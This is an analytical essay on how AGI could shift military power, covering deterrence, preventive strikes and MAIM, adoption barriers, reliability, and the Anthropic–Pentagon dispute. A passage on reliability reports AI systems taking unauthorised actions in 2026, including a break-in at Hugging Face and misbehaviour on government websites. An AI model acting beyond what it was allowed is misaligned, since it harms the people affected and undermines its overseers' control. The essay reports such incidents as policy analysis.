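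Pimpale's case is strongest if one country stays well ahead for years. Today's open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, and building a global satellite network would probably take longer than that. A follower that got similar AI a few months after the leader could make its own missiles and decoys cheaper before the leader finished the network. But a follower short of chips or factories could lag in military hardware for much longer.

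Deterrence could also survive but become more dangerous. Putting weapons on higher alert makes them harder to destroy, but leaves less time to check whether a warning is real. Suppose this raised the chance of an accidental launch from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one such launch would rise from about 2 to 18 per cent. Winter-Levy makes a similar point about governments that give junior officers the authority to launch weapons, in case an enemy cuts off communications. A state could therefore become less safe by preparing for a disarming strike that its rival could never have carried out.

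### What superior force can't buy

If nuclear deterrence holds, a country with AGI could still try to coerce its rivals with threats. Whether the target gives way depends on how much damage it expects, how likely it thinks the other side is to carry out the threat, and how much it values what it would have to give up. Suppose carrying out the threat would do 500 units of damage, and the target thinks the stronger state is 10 per cent likely to do it. The expected damage from refusing is 50 units, so the target might give up a fishing ground worth 20 but not a province worth 100. If AGI doubled the damage the stronger state could do, the expected damage would rise to 100, and the target might consider giving up the province. It still wouldn't surrender its independence, which its leaders might value at 1,000.

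The target's nuclear weapons make the threat less credible. If the target could retaliate against cities, it might put the chance of an attack at only 2 per cent. Even if an attack would do twice as much damage, the expected loss from refusing would then be 20.

Fearon compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more can bid higher. According to Winter-Levy, the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's economic strength but little ability to make it do things it strongly opposes. If AGI doubled their economies, they would have two thousand times its economic strength but much the same difficulty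 coercing it.

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers also dispute places that aren't vital to them. Fearon thinks the first state to exploit AGI on the battlefield could seize some such territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh partly because it adopted drones early. He also worries that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Once several states had AGI, he guesses it would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground while sensors track them.

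Winning a war might not settle the dispute, as in Afghanistan and Iraq. American forces overthrew both governments within weeks, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021. An invader can destroy an army with firepower, but to leave a stable government behind it also needs local police, judges and officials whom people are willing to obey, and it can't make people accept them as legitimate.

AGI could help an occupier more than past technology did. It could translate every conversation, run ministries and watch the whole population. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian government impossible to overthrow. The failures in Afghanistan and Iraq are therefore a better guide to AGI's usefulness for a state that wants a self-governing ally than for one willing to rule by surveillance indefinitely.

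Even a monopoly on usable nuclear weapons might not bring political control, since a threat to destroy a city isn't credible in a dispute over, say, tariffs. The United States had such a monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use it to dominate the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to leaders' belief that the public wouldn't tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack. Weisiger adds that nuclear powers have often struggled in conflicts with countries that had no nuclear weapons.

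### Stopping the leader before it gets there

Other states could balance against the leader before it coerces them, by building up their own forces, sharing AI with each other or forming alliances. Some might seek nuclear weapons, since North Korea's experience suggests that a small arsenal can offset an enormous economic disadvantage. A leader that used AGI to threaten its neighbours could therefore face more nuclear powers than before.

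They could also attack the leader's AI industry before it produced a decisive advantage. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, considers such preventive attacks the most relevant route from an AGI race to war. The attacks could range from deniable sabotage to missile strikes. The idea has a precedent in the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Mueller notes that Beijing might see little reason to attack if it expected to copy American AI and put it to better use. An attack would also destroy what Chinese spies might otherwise steal.

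A limited attack might cause only a short delay. Suppose a country's AI computing power is growing 3.3-fold a year, the world average given earlier, and an attack destroys half of it. If new chips kept arriving on schedule and the country had buildings and electricity for them, it would return to its previous level in about four months. An attack that also stopped the supply of chips could delay the country for years, but would be much more likely to start a major war.

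Leaders' beliefs about AGI could determine whether they attack a rival. Suppose a government thinks losing the race would do it 100 units of harm and starting a war now would do it 30. If it sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival will gain a decisive advantage, the expected harm from waiting is 20, so it has no reason to attack. If alarming claims raise its estimate to 40 per cent, the expected harm rises to 40, and attacking begins to look worthwhile, provided that it expects the attack to work. Mueller therefore advises the United States not to oversell AGI's military potential, although AI companies have good commercial reasons to oversell it.

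Two contributors to the volume disagree about whether faster progress makes the race more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other has, so faster and more open progress might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger because racing leads companies and states to neglect safety. In a report for CNAS, Stokes (2026) recommends that Washington run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The exercise could expose the risks of intervening, but Beijing might take it as a sign that Washington was preparing to intervene.

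### Threaten the rival's AI, or protect your own?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to turn the threat of preventive attack into a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state bid aggressively for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting by covertly disrupting the training of its models and, in the extreme, attacking its data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this situation already largely exists. To keep it stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

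MAIM's name deliberately resembles mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which both sides can retaliate. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which has been stable because neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides would be permanently ready to strike first. He also doubts that either the United States or China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

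Rivals would also struggle to know when to act. American and British aircraft detected the Soviet Union's secret nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, as the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts. An AI project that crossed a dangerous threshold would leave no such trace. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress, which is harder than its proponents acknowledge. Rivals that waited for clear evidence might be too late to stop the project, but acting on weak evidence might start a war over an ordinary commercial model.

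AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the proposal, arguing that intelligence agencies already have reason to spy on rival AI projects and prepare ways to disrupt them, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. It also regards sabotaging a bid for dominance as self-defence rather than aggression. The first argument is convincing about espionage and limited sabotage, but it doesn't show that open threats against data centres would make either side more cautious.

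Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make itself harder to hurt by strengthening its AI industry against attack and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy aims to keep the United States safe whichever country gets ahead in AGI, so that no government feels it must attack before it is too late. It doesn't try to win the AGI race or slow it down. Mazarr makes a similar case for resilience and also proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI. Mueller and Mazarr are colleagues at RAND who co-wrote an earlier critique of MAIM, so their views aren't independent.

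Rideout and MAIM conflict over how exposed AI data centres should be. An attacker that can destroy five data centres could eliminate all of a country's AI computing power if it is concentrated in five sites, but only a tenth if it is spread evenly over 50. Rideout therefore favours dispersal, even though duplicating equipment and security would cost money and might slow AI development. But dispersal could weaken the threat that MAIM relies on to restrain the country.

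Rideout looks like the safer choice if AGI arrives gradually, because resilience would also help against terrorists, accidents and ordinary cyberattacks. It offers less protection against a sudden breakthrough that no preparation could withstand, the case that most worries Hendrycks and his co-authors. But sabotage would also be least reliable in that case, since rivals would have little time to notice the breakthrough and agree on what to do.

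## Adoption and reliability: why a state may get less than its systems can do

A state could gain little from AGI even if no rival attacked it. Its firms might be slow to change how they work, its officers might not trust the system, or the system's mistakes might do more harm than the system did good. The company that owned the system might also refuse to let the armed forces use it as they wished. Earlier technologies met many of the same obstacles, but AGI, unlike them, might be able to do some of the work of adoption itself.

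### Inventing electricity and using it

The country that invents a technology often isn't the one that gains most from it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a general-purpose technology, one that almost every industry can use, makes a country powerful only when large numbers of ordinary firms adopt it. He calls the habit of judging countries by their inventions the "innovation fallacy". *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) applies this idea to armed forces.

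Electricity is an example. A nineteenth-century factory usually had one steam engine, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many of the first owners to buy an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts, so the work went on much as before. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt their factories so that work moved in sequence from one machine to the next. Power stations began selling electricity in the 1880s, but productivity in American manufacturing didn't rise sharply until the 1920s.

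One of Ding's cases is machine tools, which cut and shape metal. American firms used them to make interchangeable parts for guns, then for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Germany led in chemical inventions, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding attributes this partly to America's large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers.

Suppose country A invents a technology that makes any firm using it 50 per cent more productive, and country B gets it five years later. Each year after getting it, another 2 per cent of A's firms adopt it, compared with 5 per cent of B's. By the ninth year after A began, a larger share of firms use it in B than in A. Twenty years after A began, the technology has raised output by 20 per cent in A and 37.5 per cent in B.

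If AGI instead installed itself so quickly that another 20 per cent of firms adopted it each year in both countries, every firm in A would be using it before the first firm in B started. At that point A would have the whole 50 per cent gain and B would have none. Faster adoption within each country therefore makes it more important to be first, and Ding's argument would apply less to AGI than to electricity. But A's advantage also depends on how much earlier it gets AGI. If B got AGI seven months after A instead of five years, A's output advantage would never exceed about 6 per cent.

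### Battleship admirals and aircraft carriers

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) uses his adoption-capacity theory to explain how innovations spread among armed forces. The theory says this depends mainly on how much an innovation costs and how far an organisation has to change to use it. Expensive hardware limits an innovation to rich countries, and an innovation spreads faster if businesses want the same technology. Organisational change is hardest when it alters what a force regards as its main task or threatens its most prestigious officers. Horowitz thinks the balance of power is most likely to shift when an innovation requires a lot of organisational change, because the strongest countries may be unable to change enough.

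The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and mainly wanted aircraft to help battleships aim. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, even with that example to copy.

Horowitz expected military AI to follow the same pattern. Project Maven's software for analyzing drone footage was fairly easy to adopt because it doesn't threaten any high-status job. By contrast, the US military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot.

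Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes a similar case. In Iraq in 2006 an American brigade combined Apache helicopters with drones, and its commander said that mission success rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. The Army then treated drones mainly as assistants to helicopter pilots. From 2014 it paired Apaches with the Shadow, an older drone that was slower to launch and less able to fly in strong winds. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war, but the Army kept the programme until 2025. The problem was partly reluctance to change and partly persistence with a change that had failed.

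Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, so his theory needs adjusting for AGI. He expected algorithms to need much less computing power once trained, which would make them cheap to copy and use. An AGI workforce would need large data centres for as long as it worked, and the cost would slow its spread. It would also require more organisational change than aircraft carriers did, because it could threaten the jobs of staff officers and perhaps of generals. By Horowitz's reasoning, AGI could therefore shift power towards whichever major country was most willing to reorganise its armed forces. He briefly says he thinks one country is unlikely to get far enough ahead in AGI to consolidate its advantage before others catch up.

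### Could AGI install itself?

AGI would help most where skill is in short supply. A shipyard with no programmers could give AGI its manuals and records and ask it to write the software, plan the changeover and coach the workers. Armed forces could use it in the same way. An Army manager said in 2024 that the service's data were scattered and unlabelled, which made it hard to train AI on them. AGI could sort and label those data, but it couldn't recover what nobody had recorded. Steckler cites a Navy official who said that the Navy captured only a tiny share of the data its warships produced.

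Militaries often receive new equipment before they have a doctrine for fighting with it. AGI could draft that doctrine overnight and test it in simulations. Soldiers would still have to practise together, although AGI might let them practise more often and learn more each time.

Vested interests would be much harder to remove. The US Air Force has tried for over a decade to retire its Global Hawk surveillance drone and spend the money on a better one, but congressional committees have repeatedly stopped it. Members of both parties also defended a troubled class of warship for years to protect the thousands of jobs that depended on it. Even if AGI wrote a persuasive case for scrapping the ships, the shipbuilders could use it to argue persuasively for keeping them.

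Unlike other obstacles to adoption, a law can express a choice that people want to keep. A statute may require a doctor's signature on a prescription or a public hearing before anyone builds a power station. AGI could fill in the forms in seconds, but only a legislature could remove the requirement, and it might prefer slower adoption to less accountability.

Suppose a factory needs 30 months to adopt a new production method: 12 to train staff, 6 to plan, 6 to get permits and 6 to rebuild the production line. If AGI did all the planning and made the training unnecessary, adoption would be two and a half times as fast, but the permits and rebuilding would still take 12 months. Even in software, where there is no production line to rebuild, the company in He and colleagues' study took ten months to come close to its goal of doubling output with today's tools.

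### Hundreds of drones instead of thousands

The Pentagon's record suggests that buying new weapons can be as hard as inventing them. Its Replicator programme, begun in 2023, was meant to deliver several thousand autonomous systems by August 2025. It delivered only hundreds, according to Steckler, and most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine. Ukraine can buy more than a hundred ordinary attack drones for the price of one Switchblade.

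Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy. The programme had no budget of its own, so it used the armed services' money and had to follow their contracting procedures. A committee of officers, some of whom may have lacked technical expertise, chose the aircraft, and two separate offices managed the purchase of the Switchblade. AGI could have compared the aircraft and written the contracts, but it couldn't have merged the offices without someone's permission.

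Testing adds more time. The US Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012 and flew it a year later, but didn't clear it for operations until 2019. In 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of the aircraft. Before the full-scale invasion, Ukraine took one or two years to approve an uncrewed system. It can now do so in as little as two weeks, because its drones are cheap enough to abandon if they fail. The United States can sometimes move quickly too. It awarded a $30 million contract for the LUCAS attack drone in the summer of 2025 and was using the drone in combat less than a year later.

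Software can spread faster than weapons, but its effect still depends on them. According to an American official cited by Steckler, computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude to the Maven system raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war in Iran, or about 340 a day. If these figures count targets in the same way, which they may not, the military could process almost 15 times as many targets as it struck. Aircraft, munitions and the number of targets worth hitting presumably limited the number of strikes.

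Steckler's evidence comes mostly from the United States and Ukraine, so it doesn't show whether China adopts military AI faster. One reason it might, Horowitz suggests, is that autocratic governments often distrust their own people and so are drawn to handing some military decisions to algorithms. He also thinks leading powers, especially the United States, are most at risk of failing to adapt, because they can believe they are ahead until it is too late.

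### A hundred steps without a mistake

An AI that gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100).

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The table assumes that mistakes are independent and that a single one ruins the task, but in most work some mistakes can be corrected. If a second AI checks every step and catches nine mistakes in ten, reliability per step rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, and the chance of finishing a hundred steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent. If the checker is a copy of the same model and misses half of the mistakes, the chance rises only to 61 per cent. Human organisations also rely on checks, and AGI that matched people overall should be good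 at finding errors. Its reliability in situations unlike any it had seen before would be harder to establish, and wars create many of these.

How reliable a system must be depends on how much harm a failure would do. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of Ukrainian drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A failure rate of one in four is acceptable for a cheap drone when a human pilot would fail more often, but it would be disastrous for an AI controlling a capital city's air defences.

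Officers may also refuse to use a system that would have worked. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Better training might have given enough confidence to go ahead, but delaying an untried update during a battle was also reasonable.

A more worrying kind of failure is when an AI competently does something nobody authorised. Several such incidents happened in 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face. In October Anthropic reported new AI misbehaviour, some of it on US government websites, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. AI companies paused some of their work after the year's incidents, and one shelved a planned release. These delays seem to have lasted weeks or months rather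 than years, since OpenAI released a new flagship model in November. The delays involved today's AI, but they are good evidence that developers will sometimes hold back a capable model because they can't control it, even when they have strong commercial reasons to hurry.

Such a pause would do much more harm once an economy depended on AGI. If a country had to switch off a million AI workers for two weeks, it would lose about 38,000 worker-years of labour. If they were all copies of one model, the country might have to switch them all off at once, and a rival might attack while they were off.

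Keeping people in charge reduces the danger but slows the system down. Pentagon policy requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that leaves a lot of discretion. American pilots report waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. If an officer took five minutes to approve each of the 5,000 targets that Maven can process in a day, the work would take about 52 officers on eight-hour shifts. At an hour per target, it would take 625.

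### Deploying it anyway

A government that feared losing a war might accept all these risks. Steckler expects an all-out war with an equal opponent to lower most of the barriers to military AI, because political leaders would fund more research, reviews would be quicker and officers would be more willing to adopt new tools. But American factories couldn't immediately replace Chinese drone components, and fitting new systems into a large force would still be complicated. He also warns that by then it might be too late to redesign training and supply, which gives a government a reason to hurry before a war begins.

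Suppose a state expects a war but doesn't know when. It has an AI system that would raise its military strength by 30 per cent if it worked and lower it by 50 per cent if it failed. Without further testing, the system has an 80 per cent chance of working, so the expected gain from deploying it now is 14 per cent. Six months of tests would raise the chance to 95 per cent and the expected gain to 26 per cent, but if the war began during the tests, the state would have to fight without the system. On these numbers, the state should test unless it thinks the chance of war within six months is at least 46 per cent.

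A frightened government might overestimate that chance. It could also expect its forces to learn by using the system, which would make early deployment more attractive than the calculation suggests. Miles Brundage argues in Kreps and colleagues' volume that racing leads states to neglect safety. His argument applies here, since each side may deploy early mainly because it expects the other to do so.

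Armed forces have had problems with rushed weapons before. In Vietnam, US Marines had to fight with M-16 rifles that often failed, because the military had issued them too quickly. The THAAD missile defence system repeatedly failed tests in the 1990s, and its manufacturer blamed rushed development and poor quality control. The Army didn't get the first system until 2008, 16 years after the original contract.

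The Pentagon has already reduced its capacity for testing. In May 2025 it ordered cuts of nearly 74 per cent to the staff of its testing office and 80 per cent to the office's budget. Two former directors of testing warned that troops might get new weapons that fail when they are most needed. The cuts could make sense for cheap drones, which units can test in the field and stop using if they fail. They are much riskier for an AI that coordinates a fleet, since its first realistic test might be in a war.

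### When the supplier says no

The US military gets its most advanced AI models from private companies, which may object to some of the military's plans. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. The company dropped its ban on AI for weapons in 2025.

The most serious dispute so far is between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The company signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, but wouldn't allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using it for any lawful purpose. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he accepted that the military should make operational decisions, but argued that today's AI isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

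On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) notes that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the government in one court in California and another in Washington.

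Anthropic won in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models running in national security systems. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she also noted that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply its technology, which would have treated the company as essential.

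Anthropic lost in Washington, where a federal appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised. The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but the ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains.

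Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October and says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the administration urged the full court on 18 November to refuse. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. That prediction rests on limited evidence, three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in the executive's favour.

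The dispute harms both sides. If the official's figures for Maven are right, removing Claude without a replacement would cut the number of targets the Pentagon could process by 80 per cent. But the Pentagon can turn to other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts with it without the limits that Anthropic wanted, though both then faced criticism and resignations. As long as several companies have similar models, the military loses some time to testing and retraining when one company refuses, but probably not the capability itself.

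If only one company had AGI, the government would have to accept the company's terms, do without the system or take control of it. Soldiers could occupy the data centres within hours, but the government would still need people who knew how to run and improve the model, and some of them might resign. The government would depend on them less if the AGI could do their work.
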